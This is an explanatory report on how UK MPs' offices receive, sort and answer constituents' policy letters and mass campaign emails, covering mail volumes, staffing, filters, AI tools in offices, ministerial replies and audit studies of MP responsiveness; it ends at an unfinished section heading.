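# Writing to and meeting UK MPs about policy: surgeries, letters and mass email campaigns

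## What do constituents write to MPs about, and how much of it is policy?

Anyone who lives in the United Kingdom can raise a concern with the Member of Parliament (MP) who represents their area in the elected House of Commons. They can write, email, telephone, or attend a surgery, where the MP meets members of the public one at a time. Many people want help with a personal problem. Others want the MP to take a position on a public issue, sometimes because an organisation asked them to get in touch. Charities, trade unions and, more recently, groups worried about the risks of advanced AI give their supporters ready-made emails to send or encourage them to book a meeting.

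The UK has 650 constituencies, each with one MP. In *A brief history of taking the constituent seriously*, Andrew Blick counts everyone who lives in a constituency as a constituent, whether or not they can vote and whoever they vote for. The House of Commons Library, which does research for MPs, puts the average at about 73,000 constituents per MP. MPs have no formal job description, so they decide how to divide their time between constituents and parliamentary work.

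By convention, MPs do not deal with other MPs' constituents. w4mp's *Everyday Tasks*, a guide for people who work in MPs' offices, notes that people often quote a "strict parliamentary protocol" which nobody has clearly defined. It advises staff to use common sense and refer other MPs' constituents to their own MP. A campaign supporter therefore gains little by writing to a sympathetic MP who represents another constituency.

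Most MPs hold surgeries weekly or fortnightly, mainly to discuss the more complex personal cases, according to the anthropologist Emma Crewe in *Recognising the role played by MPs' staff*. Blick writes that 90% of MPs already held surgeries by the end of the 1960s. *MPs and their constituencies* (Judge and Partos, 2018) lists libraries, village halls, supermarkets, pubs and an ice cream van among the venues. Some MPs let people drop in, but the number asking for appointments has grown since June 2016, when Jo Cox, the MP for Batley and Spen, was murdered while at work in her constituency.

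Constituents' requests to MPs fall into two broad kinds. Casework is help with a personal problem, such as housing, benefits or immigration. The MP's office writes to or phones the council, government department or company responsible and presses for an answer. Policy correspondence asks for the MP's view or action on a public question. It includes the individually written letter (or email), which a constituent composes in their own words even if a campaign prompted it, and the template email, which a campaign drafts and many people send with little or no change. Both usually contain an ask, the specific thing the constituent wants done, such as signing a statement or writing to a minister.

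Casework and policy are not always easy to separate. Someone whose visa application has stalled may also want the immigration rules changed. MPs' staff don't always separate them either. One staff member quoted in PoliticsHome's *There is a hidden crisis inside MPs' offices* described keeping a "policy casework spreadsheet".

### Who works in an MP's office

MPs hire and manage their own staff, while the Independent Parliamentary Standards Authority (IPSA), a public body created in 2009, sets the staffing budget and runs the payroll. The Institute for Government's *What support are MPs given to do their jobs?* describes this budget as designed to cover up to five full-time employees. IPSA's *Provisional staffing budgets for 2026-2027* (2026) sets it at £276,540 for most MPs and £296,080 for those in the London area.

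Just over 3,500 people worked for MPs in 2023. According to Crewe, who draws on a study from that year and IPSA's records, 39% of staff did constituency casework, 34% research and policy, and 26% administration. Spread evenly over 650 offices, that is about two caseworkers (who deal with constituents' problems and often draft the replies), slightly fewer than two researchers and one or two administrators per office. These figures predate the 2024 general election, and job categories are a rough guide to what staff do, because staff help each other out and the casework category includes some communications work.

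The policy share may also be too high for a typical office. The Open University's *Our democracy is made worse by casework*, a first-person account, describes a normal backbencher's team as one parliamentary assistant, two or three caseworkers, an office manager and a communications officer, and says only the assistant regularly deals with policy. On either count, a letter about legislation goes to one or two people, who may not stay long. Only 36% of the staff MPs employed in February 2020 were still in post four years later, according to PoliticsHome's account of MPs' offices, even though there was no general election in between.

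### How much arrives

The best long-run figures are for paper mail. PoliticsHome's *The Professor Will See You Now* gives almost five million items of post to Westminster in 2005, just over 1.2 million in 2019 and fewer than a million a year now. Parliamentary answers on the website Parallel Parliament give 858,483 items in 2020, 721,005 in 2023 (*Palace of Westminster*, 2024) and 828,242 in 2025 (*Parliamentary Estate*, 2026). The fall seems to have stopped, at least for now.

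These totals cover the whole parliamentary estate, including the House of Lords, the unelected second chamber. Officials do not count post for the two Houses separately, but they estimated that about a quarter of the 2025 post was for the Lords. The remaining 620,000 or so items would come to about 18 a week for each MP if all of them were addressed to MPs, which is unlikely. The totals also exclude post sent to MPs' constituency offices.

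Older figures are less reliable, and two of them contradict each other. Blick, citing a 2005 article by Oonagh Gay, reports that the Commons received 10,000 letters a week in 1964 and 40,000 a week in 1997. In Hansard (1996), the official record of Parliament, the MP answering for the Commons gave a Royal Mail estimate of 35,000 items every sitting day and said the House kept no record of its own. At roughly 150 sitting days a year, the Royal Mail estimate implies about five million items annually, which fits the 2005 total, while the 1997 weekly figure implies about two million.

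Estimates per MP are also hard to reconcile with other figures. *Communicating with the Public More Effectively* (Soo, Weinberg and Dommett, 2020) estimates that an MP has received about 28,800 emails, 11,520 letters and 5,760 calls a year since the 2010s. Across 650 MPs, that would be about 7.5 million letters a year, six times all the post that reached Westminster in 2019. Both figures could be right only if constituency offices received more than four-fifths of letters to MPs.

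Their email figure looks more plausible, but only because it is similar to what individual offices report. For *Casework Crisis*, a 2026 article in Parliament's *The House* magazine, Alice Lilly interviewed Hollie Wickens, who has worked for Labour MPs since the late 2010s. Wickens's first office could expect around 1,000 emails a month, and her present one can get double that. Ben Lake, the Plaid Cymru MP for Ceredigion Preseli, told Lilly that he opened about 40 new cases a month in 2017 and now opens 150. These two recollections, one of which compares different MPs' offices, are not enough to estimate a national rate of growth.

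Some MPs publish annual totals. Lilly collected several from Facebook posts at the end of 2025. Kate Dearden, the Labour MP for Halifax, reported 8,925 resolved cases and 16,764 emails answered, while Stephen Morgan in Portsmouth South reported 11,000 cases and 21,142 enquiries. These totals can't be reliably ranked because MPs do not count the same things. Judge and Partos give two older examples of how much the methods can differ. Phillip Lee, then the Conservative MP for Bracknell, reported 1,000 cases and an estimated 40,000 casework emails in 2016–17, or 40 emails per case. Ronnie Cowan, then the SNP MP for Inverclyde, reported more cases (3,423) than contacts with constituents (2,248). MPs also have reasons to publicise how much correspondence they receive. The political scientist Philip Cowley advised readers to treat such claims with some scepticism, particularly from opposition MPs,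 in Queen Mary University of London's *Why MPs' postbags have been so important in the Cummings row*.

### Why nobody has the figures

Each MP's office can usually look up its own caseload, but no one adds the caseloads together. Lilly's explanation is that the authorities treat MPs as 650 small businesses, so collecting figures across all of them is nobody's job.

IPSA has a strong reason to want the total because it has to justify the staffing budget, which rose from £103 million in 2019 to £184 million in 2025–26. In March 2026, the committee of MPs and lay members that scrutinises IPSA's spending questioned its chair, Richard Lloyd, and chief executive, Karen Walker, about this. The transcript, the Speaker's Committee for IPSA's *Oral evidence* (2026), is the fullest public account of the missing data. Some MPs had asked for funding for an extra employee in every office. Lloyd replied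 that IPSA had been asking for evidence of need for about seven years and still had no data across the 650 offices. It also had no clear view of how offices define casework.

Helena Dollimore, a Labour MP on the committee, suggested taking the numbers from Caseworker, the software that most offices use to track cases. Walker said IPSA had asked for them, but a team in the House had warned it about the accuracy of the data because offices use the software in different ways. Marie Goldman, a Liberal Democrat with a background in IT, then asked about the number of emails, which she said any administrator could get from a standard report in the email system. Walker had been meeting Parliament's digital service every month for about three years, partly to get email data, but conceded that IPSA did not have it yet.

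Asking the offices directly has not worked well either. In October 2025, IPSA encouraged office managers to send in their casework volumes and ran a consultation on staffing. The consultation received more than 440 responses, and 60 of them mentioned casework, according to an answer in Parallel Parliament's *Members* (2026). IPSA then promised a joint working group with the Commons authorities to assess the evidence.

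Government departments, by contrast, do count the correspondence they receive from MPs and peers. *The correspondence system is adrift from its purpose* (Watts, 2026) reports a total of 181,927 items in 2025, based on Cabinet Office data. Much of this began as letters from constituents, but the total covers only what parliamentarians passed on to ministers, not what they answered themselves or left unanswered.

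### From postcards to web forms

Policy correspondence has grown partly because it has become easier to send. Campaigns once printed postcards that supporters had only to sign, stamp and post. Fax machines offered a faster route. The timeline in the Digital Humanities Institute's *From telegrams to Twitter* records that members of the public sent Neil Kinnock letters, faxes and greetings cards urging him to stay as Labour leader after the party lost the 1992 election.

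In 2000 volunteers launched FaxYourMP, a website that faxed typed messages to the right MP's office. Its successor, WriteToThem, opened in 2005 under the charity mySociety. Users enter a postcode and write a message, and the site identifies their representatives and delivers it. WriteToThem carried 29,976 messages to MPs in its first year and 90,184 in 2015–16. Emailing an MP was still unusual when the site began. Blick cites research from 2004 in which 10% of people had contacted their MP in the previous two or three years, and only a tenth of those had used email.

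Campaign groups later adopted their own tools, which look up the MP in the same way but also fill in the text. The supporter only has to type a name and postcode and press a button. Watts expects volumes could rise again now that AI makes drafting almost effortless.

### How much of it is policy

Most messages to MPs are probably about policy, though casework probably creates most of the work. Lilly, whose article is based on interviews with MPs and staff, reports that policy and campaign enquiries tend to make up a larger share of the inbox, but that casework usually takes more work per message because one case can lead to several email chains, calls and meetings. She gives no percentages.

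The closest thing to a measurement comes from mySociety's *New report* on WriteToThem. Researchers surveyed the site's users about their messages, then used machine learning and large language models to group and label anonymised summaries. They sorted 5,400 messages from July to September 2025 into casework, where one person wants a problem solved, and campaigning, where the writer argues for a policy. Campaigning dominated the messages to MPs, while casework was more common in messages to local councillors. The leading campaign subjects were Gaza, climate policy and digital ID, and the leading casework subjects included housing, local services, health and anti-social behaviour.

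Campaign messages were concentrated in less deprived areas, whereas casework was spread more evenly, although mySociety thinks that even casework probably under-represents the most deprived groups. Still, mySociety's *Impact report 2025/26* counts 10,800 messages sent through the site in a year from the most deprived tenth of areas, to representatives of all kinds. mySociety's *Assessing success in Civic Tech* (2019) found that users in the most deprived three-tenths of areas were more likely to be writing for the first time, and in the 2025 data first-time writers were more likely to send casework. This suggests that many people in poorer areas first write to their representative about a personal problem, though neither analysis tested that directly.

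Policy correspondence comes disproportionately from better-off parts of the country, so it may not reflect local opinion. Some MPs suspect this. MPs from several parties complained to the think tank Demos that it was hard to reach beyond the "usual suspects", its researchers wrote in PoliticsHome. However, the deprivation finding classifies people by neighbourhood, so a well-off retired lawyer on a poor street counts as writing from a deprived area.

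It is uncertain how far the finding extends beyond WriteToThem because, as mySociety acknowledges, the site carries only a portion of all correspondence and there is little information on whether its users are typical. If every MP's office received the 2,000 emails a month that Wickens described, the total for one quarter would be 3.9 million, and mySociety's sample would equal about 0.14% of that. The sample also includes messages to councillors, and excluding them would make the percentage lower.

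The sample also leaves out template emails sent through a campaign's own tool rather than WriteToThem, so the true share of policy correspondence could be higher than the share in the sample. But it also leaves out people who telephone or go to a surgery, most of whom probably have casework, and counting them could lower the share. The sample covers only three months, so a few big news stories can dominate the list of subjects.

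On balance, the direction of the result is believable, because Lilly's interviewees, who see whole inboxes, describe the same pattern, but its size is unknown. The split between individually written letters and template emails, which matters most to anyone planning a campaign, is also unknown. Both Lilly and mySociety put the two in the same category, although some offices treat them quite differently.

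## What happens to a policy letter after it reaches an MP's office?

Parliament has no set procedure for answering constituents, so each MP's office works out its own, but MPs and their staff describe a similar sequence. Software filters the message, then someone checks the sender's address, decides what kind of message it is and drafts a reply. The MP may or may not read the reply before it goes out. If a constituent emails her MP to ask for a law requiring independent safety tests of advanced AI models, a member of staff will probably read her email first, and the MP may never see it.

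The most detailed staff guidance, w4mp's *Everyday Tasks*, is also the oldest evidence, and it describes an office full of paper. w4mp replaced it in 2003 but left it online, with some later corrections, because much of it was still useful. Newer accounts come from MPs' websites, interviews and former staff. For example, Claudia Davey's *The Slop Gap* (2026) draws on 18 months in an MP's office.

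### Filters and blocked copies

An email to an MP has to pass through filtering software before anyone reads it. Bad language can send a message into the MP's anti-abuse filter, according to mySociety's 2016 post *I created a template for writing to an MP*. Plenty of unwanted mail still gets through. In a November 2025 Commons exchange reproduced by Westminster Brief, an MP speaking for the House authorities called this a known problem with no easy solution.

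WriteToThem itself blocks copied messages. Its software looks for identical or near-identical wording, mySociety tells MPs. Campaigns that send supporters to the site must not give them text to paste. Under the terms in WriteToThem's *Campaigning*, wilfully ignoring this rule triggers filters that freeze the supporters' messages.

One reason for the rule, according to mySociety's *Improvements to WriteToThem*, is that MPs have told the charity they are far more likely to ignore identical messages or give them less weight. The charity also wants MPs to trust that each message comes from a real person with something of their own to say. WriteToThem's *Questions and answers* quotes an unnamed parliamentary researcher, who gives the example of an MP who normally gets 50 messages a day. If the MP gets 100 one day, and 50 of them are much the same, the MP learns only that somebody persuaded 50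 people to write. If 50 people write in different ways over a month, the MP is more likely to notice the topic. Those 50 letters still aren't a fair sample of the constituency, but they are harder to attribute to one organiser's mailing list.

MPs' own servers may also block copied messages. Corinna Miller of Power for People, which campaigns for local renewable energy, says in mySociety's *Mass mobilisation of supporters with WriteToThem* that this often happens, though she gives no figures. Her claim is plausible because software struggles to tell a copied message from spam. WriteToThem's *Building big impact locally* makes this point about the site's own servers, which cannot detect excellent research in a copied message.

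Any such blocking must be partial, however. mySociety estimates that WriteToThem carries only 1–2% of emails to MPs. Campaigns can send template emails through their own tools instead, and MPs and former staff describe receiving hundreds of identical emails. A campaign should therefore treat the number of emails its tool sent as an upper limit on the number that reached MPs.

### The address check and the first sort

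Next, someone checks that the sender lives in the constituency. An email signed with only a name can fail this check. w4mp gives staff a standard letter to send to people who live elsewhere. Tim Loughton, a Conservative MP until 2024, warned on his website that people who did not show they were his constituents would get no reply.

w4mp's instructions for opening the post show how a first sort works. A volunteer separates urgent items, new letters from individuals, invitations, replies on existing cases and circulars from organisations. The volunteer then bundles everything together with handwritten letters on top and circulars and briefings at the bottom. Email has removed the handwriting, but staff still have to decide what deserves attention. w4mp tells them to agree with the MP what he or she really wants to see, and to be ruthless with the rest.

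The sorter also decides whether a message is casework or policy. The email about AI tests is policy, so it goes to the parliamentary assistant or researcher, if the office has one with time. If the constituent had written about her stalled benefits claim, a caseworker would have taken it, probably sooner.

### Why casework comes first

Lilly found that offices generally deal first with people who need specific and sometimes urgent help. In an example from w4mp, a constituent goes to meet a relative at an airport, learns that an immigration officer has refused the relative entry, and rings the MP's office because the removal is set for seven the next morning. A question about legislation can usually wait a week without harming anyone.

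Estelle Warhurst, who has managed MPs' offices for more than 20 years, told Lilly that staff sometimes deal with constituents who are in a mental health crisis and suicidal. Rethink Mental Illness, which published *MPs’ offices acting as ‘hidden mental health service’, research reveals* (2026), has called for better support for these staff and a change in how Parliament manages such cases.

MPs' staff have little spare time. In a 2026 survey of 627 of them, reported by PoliticsHome, 64% said they had difficulty meeting the demands of the job within the expected time. Davey puts the previous year's figure at under 50% and says staff estimated that their email had doubled in a year. Staff under strain may have been more likely to respond to the survey, so the exact percentages may not be reliable.

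MPs also have their own reasons to favour casework. The mySociety researcher Alex Parsons suggested to Lilly that backbenchers have so little power over legislation that helping individuals can be more rewarding. Casework can also win votes. Not every MP puts it first, though. The former staffer who wrote the Open University account recalls a long-serving minister who took up a constituent's case only if he felt strongly about it, because he thought his job was to legislate.

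Some offices tell constituents how long a reply may take. Davey's office answered every email with an automatic message that gave a longer deadline for answering mass campaign emails, and constituents often felt this deadline was too long. A holding reply like this only acknowledges receipt. The constituent who wrote about AI tests might get one within seconds without learning her MP's view.

### Who writes the answer, and who reads it

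An email sent through a campaign's tool may be one of hundreds with the same text. Staff group these emails and send the same standard reply to everyone who wrote on the subject. Ben Bradley, a Conservative MP until 2024, explained on his website that he could usually send only a standard response because a campaign could generate hundreds of identical emails. He posted his answers to the most common campaigns online.

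Sending the same reply to everyone who asks the same question is reasonable. It also keeps the MP from sending campaigners slightly different statements that they could compare. However, Davey recalls that bulk replies still took hours of the office's time, although each constituent had spent less than a minute on the original email. The former staffer in the Open University account says offices have to log and answer every standardised email or face criticism online.

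Two sources suggest that the expectation of some reply to such emails has grown, though they can't establish a trend. w4mp told staff that they had no obligation to answer every letter, particularly an obvious "round robin" to many MPs. By 2026, Davey thought most MPs could not stay silent, because constituents regard unresponsiveness as one of an MP's worst faults.

An individually written letter is more likely than a mass email to get an individual reply. Lilly reports that some MPs try to write individual responses where they can, especially to specific policy enquiries. Lizzi Collinge, the Labour MP for Morecambe and Lunesdale, told Lilly that writing them often helps in thinking through an issue but takes time. Constituents sometimes assume that a reply written specially for them is boilerplate.

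Whoever drafts the reply can usually draw on House of Commons Library research papers, the MP's earlier statements and previous letters. w4mp recommends keeping a database of ministers' letters on each topic. When another constituent raises the same subject, staff can copy the minister's letter, hide the first constituent's name and send it out again. The minister's reply to the first person who asks a good question may therefore also go to later correspondents.

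Approval of replies is the least documented stage in published accounts. The Labour MP Mike Reader says that a human always has the final say on what leaves his office, but he doesn't specify who. An MP has good reason to read a new policy position before it goes out, because it commits them publicly. Once the MP has agreed the text, staff can probably send it to others who write about the same issue without asking again.

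An MP might see a constituent's own words when staff pick out the email, when approving a draft reply, or when signing a letter that forwards the concern to a minister. With a template email, the MP may see only one copy and a count of how many arrived.

Some of this variation is due to staffing. IPSA told MPs, in evidence published by UK Parliament, that some offices use the same funding to employ ten or more people, many of them part-time. MPs also differ in what they think the job is. Soo spent 15 months observing and interviewing MPs in English constituencies for *MPs on Standby* (2017). She found that recently elected MPs made a particular effort to advertise how accessible they were, and that MPs struggled to balance constituents' demands with their work in Parliament.

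### A comparison of staff time

No one has published timings for any of this, so all the minutes in the example below are assumptions. It compares 300 identical emails with 12 different policy letters.

| Step | 300 identical emails | 12 different letters |
|---|---|---|
| Read or recognise, check address and log | 300 × 0.5 = 150 minutes | 12 × 3 = 36 minutes |
| Research and draft | 1 × 60 = 60 minutes | 12 × 25 = 300 minutes |
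| MP reads and approves | 1 × 10 = 10 minutes | 12 × 5 = 60 minutes |
| Send and file | 300 × 0.5 = 150 minutes | 12 × 2 = 24 minutes |
| **Total** | **370 minutes (6 hours 10 minutes)** | **420 minutes (7 hours)** |

On these assumptions, the two batches take about the same time, even though one has 25 times as many messages. Each identical email takes just over a minute, compared with 35 minutes for each letter. Checking, logging and sending take up four-fifths of the time spent on the emails, whereas most of the time spent on the letters goes on working out what to say. The MP spends 10 minutes on the emails and an hour on the letters, but only because the example assumes that the MP reads every letter. In an office where staff approve replies, the MP would not spend that hour.

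The totals depend heavily on the assumptions. If software cut the checking, logging and sending to ten seconds per email, the 300 emails would take two hours. If 15 of the 300 people then complained about a generic answer, at ten minutes per complaint, that would add two and a half hours. If all 12 letters were about the same subject and each took ten minutes to draft, their total would fall to four hours.

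### Software and AI in the office

Better software could change these sums, but offices have been slow to get it. Almost every MP relies on casework software, according to an article by Reader in PoliticsHome, and w4mp noted that such programs can also flag overdue answers. Yet the interview research published by PoliticsHome found that staff frequently fall back on spreadsheets and manual processes. In most offices, staff still seem to sort the inbox themselves. Security rules often restrict offices to tools that run in a web browser and stop different systems from sharing information.

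Parliament has tested Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, for tasks such as summarising reports and correspondence. In the November 2025 exchange in Westminster Brief, one MP complained that Copilot would not manage her inbox but offered to write emails to her constituents, which she did not want. She was told that Copilot was unlikely to solve the problem. Three months later, in a second exchange on Westminster Brief, an MP described Copilot as the only AI that members were allowed to use. The MP was told that Parliament's guidance required a "human in the loop" and that its digital service was still discussing inbox tools with Microsoft.

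Some MPs were already using AI for casework. In August 2025 newspapers published photographs of Reader on a train, using ChatGPT alongside his casework software to refine a reply to a constituent. He defended himself in PoliticsHome's *MPs Are Divided Over Whether They Should Use AI*, saying he got over 500 emails a week, shared no constituents' personal data with the tool and knew of many MPs who used such tools every day. Charlotte Nichols, another Labour MP, called AI casework a data protection "minefield" and thought checking everything it produced would mean more work. Ben Obese-Jecty, a Conservative, compared AI casework to using an overseas call centre.

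Staff in the AI minister's office use AI for first drafts, meeting notes, subtitles and analysing open-ended answers from constituents, according to his senior policy adviser, Luna Mustfa, in The House's *We work for the AI minister*. They keep names, addresses and casework details out of it, and they don't use it for personal correspondence with constituents. Mustfa says it may become possible to automatically sort the hundreds of emails that arrive each day. One company already sells a tool for this. Its chief executive claims in PoliticsHome that it sorts all incoming emails into the right folders, but a sales pitch isn't evidence of how many offices use the tool or how well it works.

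Davey argues that the public should let MPs use AI on mass campaign emails so that staff can give more attention to people who need help. This is reasonable, because a standard reply involves little personal judgement once the MP has agreed the text. But public opinion may be an obstacle, as almost half of respondents in a poll Davey cites opposed MPs using AI in any capacity.

About half the emails to one Labour MP's office now involve some form of AI, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Generated Correspondence Adds to UK Public Bodies’ Workload*, which relays a report in *The Guardian*. The figure can only be a rough impression, since staff can't reliably tell whether an email involved AI. If a campaign's supporters each ask a chatbot for a differently worded email, a filter that looks for matching text may miss the emails, and staff will find them harder to group. Offices may then deal individually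 with messages that took no more effort than a template, or become suspicious of letters that people wrote themselves.

### When the MP forwards the letter to a minister

The MP can't order independent tests of AI models, but can ask the responsible minister about them. WriteToThem suggests that constituents ask their MP to pass a concern on. It says MPs will do this even if they disagree, and that an MP who agrees can add their own support. An MP who writes "my constituent has raised this" commits to much less than one who writes "I share this concern".

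The MP's office sends the letter to the department and keeps a record of it. w4mp recommends checking for overdue answers every three or four weeks and chasing them. Software may do the first sorting inside the department. The Foreign Office (FCDO) says a machine-learning tool initially handles every email to its main correspondence address. Civil servants then draft the reply, the minister signs it, and the department sends it to the MP, who passes it on to the constituent.

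Robin Watts, who drafted about 100 of these replies in four years as a civil servant, describes the process in Public Digital's *Why the UK Government correspondence system fails citizens*. Each policy team keeps a script of bullet points that officials have already cleared for public use, and the drafter picks the most relevant ones. This is quick and protects junior staff from saying something wrong or controversial, but the scripts explain and defend what the government is already doing and leave out doubts, rejected options and trade-offs. A constituent who asks why ministers have not required safety tests may therefore get a list of existing AI policies.

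Watts is only one former official, and he has an interest in reform because he now works for a consultancy that advises on public services. But his description would explain why so many ministerial letters seem to answer a slightly different question from the one asked. The constituent still gets a signed statement of government policy, and can write back to point out what it missed.

An MP who writes to a department may have to wait for a reply. In 2025, departments and agencies received 181,927 items of correspondence from MPs and peers and answered 129,167 of them (71%) within the target of 20 working days, according to the Cabinet Office's *Data on responses to correspondence from MPs and Peers in 2025* (2026). The total was 31% higher than in 2024, but 2024 was a quiet year, and Watts gives the 2023 total as 206,515.

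The average also overstates how often the departments that handle most policy questions answer on time. Just over a third of all items went to the immigration and border agencies, which answered 89% on time. The rest of government answered just under 62% on time. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which is responsible for AI policy, received 2,996 items and answered 38% on time, falling to 30% in the last three months of the year. On those figures, the constituent who wrote about AI tests would probably wait over four weeks for a reply after the department received her MP's letter.

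These figures measure only speed, so a department could reach 100% with replies that answered nobody's question. Government guidance asks for replies that are clear, accurate and helpful and deal with all or most of the points raised, but the annual data don't show how many do. Watts argues that departments put their effort into what the Cabinet Office publishes. He saw them celebrate faster replies, buy case management software and try AI drafting, but never saw a comparable effort to answer questions more fully. He wants the Cabinet Office to measure quality too, and suggests holding occasional workshops with people who have written in. Quality is harder to measure than speed, though, and a deadline at least discourages departments from leaving letters unanswered.

 

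In April 2026 an MP or peer asked what the Cabinet Office was doing to speed up its replies. Its minister, Nick Thomas-Symonds, answered that the department was committed to timely, high-quality responses and regularly reviewed its processes, including its use of new digital tools (Parallel Parliament, *Cabinet Office*, 2026).

### What else an MP can do

Writing to a minister is often the easiest thing for an MP to offer, but a constituent can ask for something more public. One option is an early day motion, a formal Commons motion that MPs sign to show support.

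| Action | What it costs the MP | What it can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Written question | A few minutes, often of a staff member's time | A published answer from the government |
| Early day motion | A signature | A public list of supporters, but almost never a debate |
| Debate | An application that may fail, then hours of preparation | A minister's reply in person and on the record |
| Public statement | Little time, but a commitment that others can hold the MP to | Publicity, and a position that constituents can quote back |
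| Amendment to a bill | Careful drafting, a suitable bill and perhaps a clash with party whips | A change in the law or, more often, an assurance from a minister |

A written question has an advantage over a letter because Parliament publishes the answer, so campaigners and journalists can use it too. The MP can also use one to chase a minister who has not replied to a letter, but answers can be late or evasive. The Commons Procedure Committee expects departments to answer 85% of written questions on time. The health department answered 55.1% of the 2,224 it received between 7 May and 11 July 2025 on time, according to a minister's letter summarised by Beyond the Vote (2025). In Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Chair to the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2025), the committee's chair complained that the Cabinet Office's rate had fallen from 89–96% in early 2024 to 69–73% in the second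 half of that year.

Individually written letters can be most useful to an MP in debates. Tim Loughton asked constituents for personal examples of why an issue mattered to them. He said an MP makes a stronger case by telling the Commons that dozens of constituents oppose a bill for particular reasons than by reporting several dozen identical letters from a lobby group. The constituent who wants AI safety tests could help by describing how the technology affects her own work or family.

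It is easier to get MPs to support a bill publicly than to get it passed. Power for People told mySociety that 322 MPs, including 128 Conservatives, backed the Local Electricity Bill, which the group had drafted. That was almost half the Commons, but MPs' support does not give a bill debating time, and the government controls most of that time. Campaigners can avoid this problem by seeking an amendment to a bill already before Parliament, though the Speaker or a committee chair must still select the amendment for debate, and a majority must vote for it.

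What a constituent should ask for also depends on the MP's job. By convention, ministers and whips do not sign early day motions or table written questions, and they cannot publicly oppose government policy without risking their posts. A constituent whose MP is a minister will get further by asking the MP to write or speak privately to the colleague responsible for the policy.

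## How often do MPs answer policy letters, and does it matter who writes?

A constituent who writes to her MP about policy has roughly an even chance of getting a reply that addresses her question. That estimate comes from one experiment with 102 MPs in 2018–19. Reply rates in other UK studies range from 21% to 91%, largely because researchers wrote to MPs about different things and defined a reply differently. In the 2018–19 experiment, whether the constituent agreed with the MP's party made no detectable difference. In a later experiment, people who said they supported the MP's party did slightly better than those who didn't, and lawyers did slightly better than cleaners.

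### How an audit study works

Asking MPs how diligently they answer letters is unreliable because they have an obvious reason to exaggerate. Audit studies avoid this problem. Researchers send officials comparable messages, randomly vary a detail such as the sender's name, and compare the replies. The method is common in research on employers. *Measuring MPs' Responsiveness* (Campbell and Bolet, 2021) cites a study for the Department for Work and Pensions in which 10.7% of job applications under white-sounding names got a response, against 6.2% of those under ethnic minority names.

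If MPs are randomly assigned to hear from a cleaner or a lawyer, their differences in party, workload and much else should roughly cancel out across many offices, so a large gap in replies probably comes from the job title. One or two emails can't show whether a particular MP is good at answering letters. Researchers also can't tell who wrote a reply, because staff may sign in the MP's name, as Bolet and Campbell (2024) acknowledge in *Does (Non-)Localness Affect MPs’ Levels of Responsiveness?*. In these experiments, a "reply from an MP" therefore means a reply from the MP's office.

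The UK audit studies measured replies, so finding out whether contact changes votes would need other experiments. An MP can write back to explain why he will vote the other way, or change his mind after letters that nobody answered.

### Real constituents with real opinions

Daniel Bischof and eight colleagues recruited real constituents for their experiment in *When Legislators Do Not Differentiate* (2026), whereas most audit studies invent them. They tested whether MPs treat constituents who agree with the MP's party on an issue differently from those who disagree. They expected MPs to favour constituents who agreed, because those people are more likely to vote for the MP.

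The cleanest test is to have two constituents with opposite opinions write to the same MP. No survey company could supply such pairs, according to Bischof, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Advantages, Challenges and Limitations of Audit Experiments with Constituents*. The team therefore paid student "ambassadors" £2 for each completed survey they collected, and looked for pairs among the respondents who were willing to write. Students agreed with each other more than the team had expected, so the ambassadors also approached family and friends at home.

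Each volunteer saw a standard letter that matched their own view and let the researchers send it from an email account in their name. The researchers spread the emails over a month so that MPs' offices would not notice the experiment, and included home addresses so that the emails would pass the offices' address checks. In a trial run, around 10% of the MPs who answered did so by post, so the researchers had to keep asking volunteers to photograph any letters they received.

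291 people sent 624 emails to 102 MPs (52 Labour, 47 Conservative and three others). They wrote about nine issues, including Brexit, student finance and immigration, and each MP received between two and ten emails.

PoliticsHome reported that 63% of the MPs sent a holding reply and fewer than half, 46%, sent a substantive one. These figures add up to more than 100%, so some offices must have sent an acknowledgement first and an answer later.

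Whether a constituent agreed with the MP's party made no detectable difference to their chance of getting a substantive reply, or to how far the MP emphasised personal views over the party's position. MPs who had rebelled against their party on the issue replied at about the same rate as loyal ones, and the size of the MP's majority didn't seem to matter.

A large bias against constituents who disagree with their MP is unlikely, but an experiment of this size could easily have missed a gap of a few percentage points. If half the 624 emails came from each side, a simple calculation gives a margin of error of about eight points either way on the difference in substantive replies. Comparing emails to the same MP may narrow that margin, but counting several emails from one office as separate evidence makes it look narrower than it is.

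The MPs represented places where the team found matching volunteers, many of them students, so these MPs were not a random sample of the Commons. The result is still good evidence for someone wondering whether to write to an MP from a party she opposes. It is also somewhat surprising, because American researchers have found that legislators treat supporters and opponents differently. One possible reason is that British MPs usually vote with their party, so the office can send both sides the same explanation of the party's position.

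### Invented constituents: a problem and a pandemic

The highest UK reply rate comes from requests for help. In *A Field Experiment on the Effects of Ethnicity and Socioeconomic Status*, Habel and Birch (2019) emailed MPs about a problem, posing as constituents. They varied the sender's job (accountant or builder) and the ethnic background suggested by the sender's name. Bolet and Campbell give the study's reply rate as 91%.

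Most of the answers were also helpful. But Habel and Birch found inequalities, particularly in how efficiently MPs dealt with constituents of different occupations and ethnicities. Ethnicity alone made only a minor difference, but working-class constituents from ethnic minorities did especially badly.

In November and December 2020, researchers in Britain, Germany and the Netherlands ran a larger experiment about policy. The British team sent two short emails, at least two weeks apart, to every MP it could reach. The invented sender worked for a large company, felt safe for now but worried about the longer-term effects of Covid-19, and asked what the MP and their party would do about the crisis. The researchers randomly varied the sender's gender and ethnicity (through the name), the sender's occupation (cleaner or lawyer), and whether the sender claimed to support the MP's party.

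Campbell and Bolet left postal addresses out of their emails. A postcode might itself have influenced the reply, for instance if staff recognised a politically marginal area, and would have made the British emails harder to compare with those in the other countries. Leaving out addresses greatly affected the results. After 161 MPs withdrew, 487 MPs and 974 emails remained. Campbell and Bolet reported that 54% had asked for an address, 21% had given a substantive reply and 26% had not replied. Nobody followed up the requests for an address.

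The team has since published very different reply rates from the same emails:

| What counts as a reply | Reply rate |
|---|---|
| Any personal reply, including a request for an address | 74% or 78% |
| A reply that does more than ask for an address, leaving out emails that got only such a request | 45% |
| A substantive reply, as a share of all the emails | 21% |

The 45% comes from *How political and social constituent traits affect the responsiveness of legislators* (Schakel, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), which covers all three countries. It is compatible with the 21%, because the same 206 replies are 45% of the roughly 460 emails left after exclusions and 21% of all 974. The two figures in the top row are harder to reconcile. Bolet and Campbell give 78% overall but 72% and 76% for the two rounds of emails, which would average 74%, the figure in the 2021 article. The 74% is probably correct.

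### Does it matter who the constituent is?

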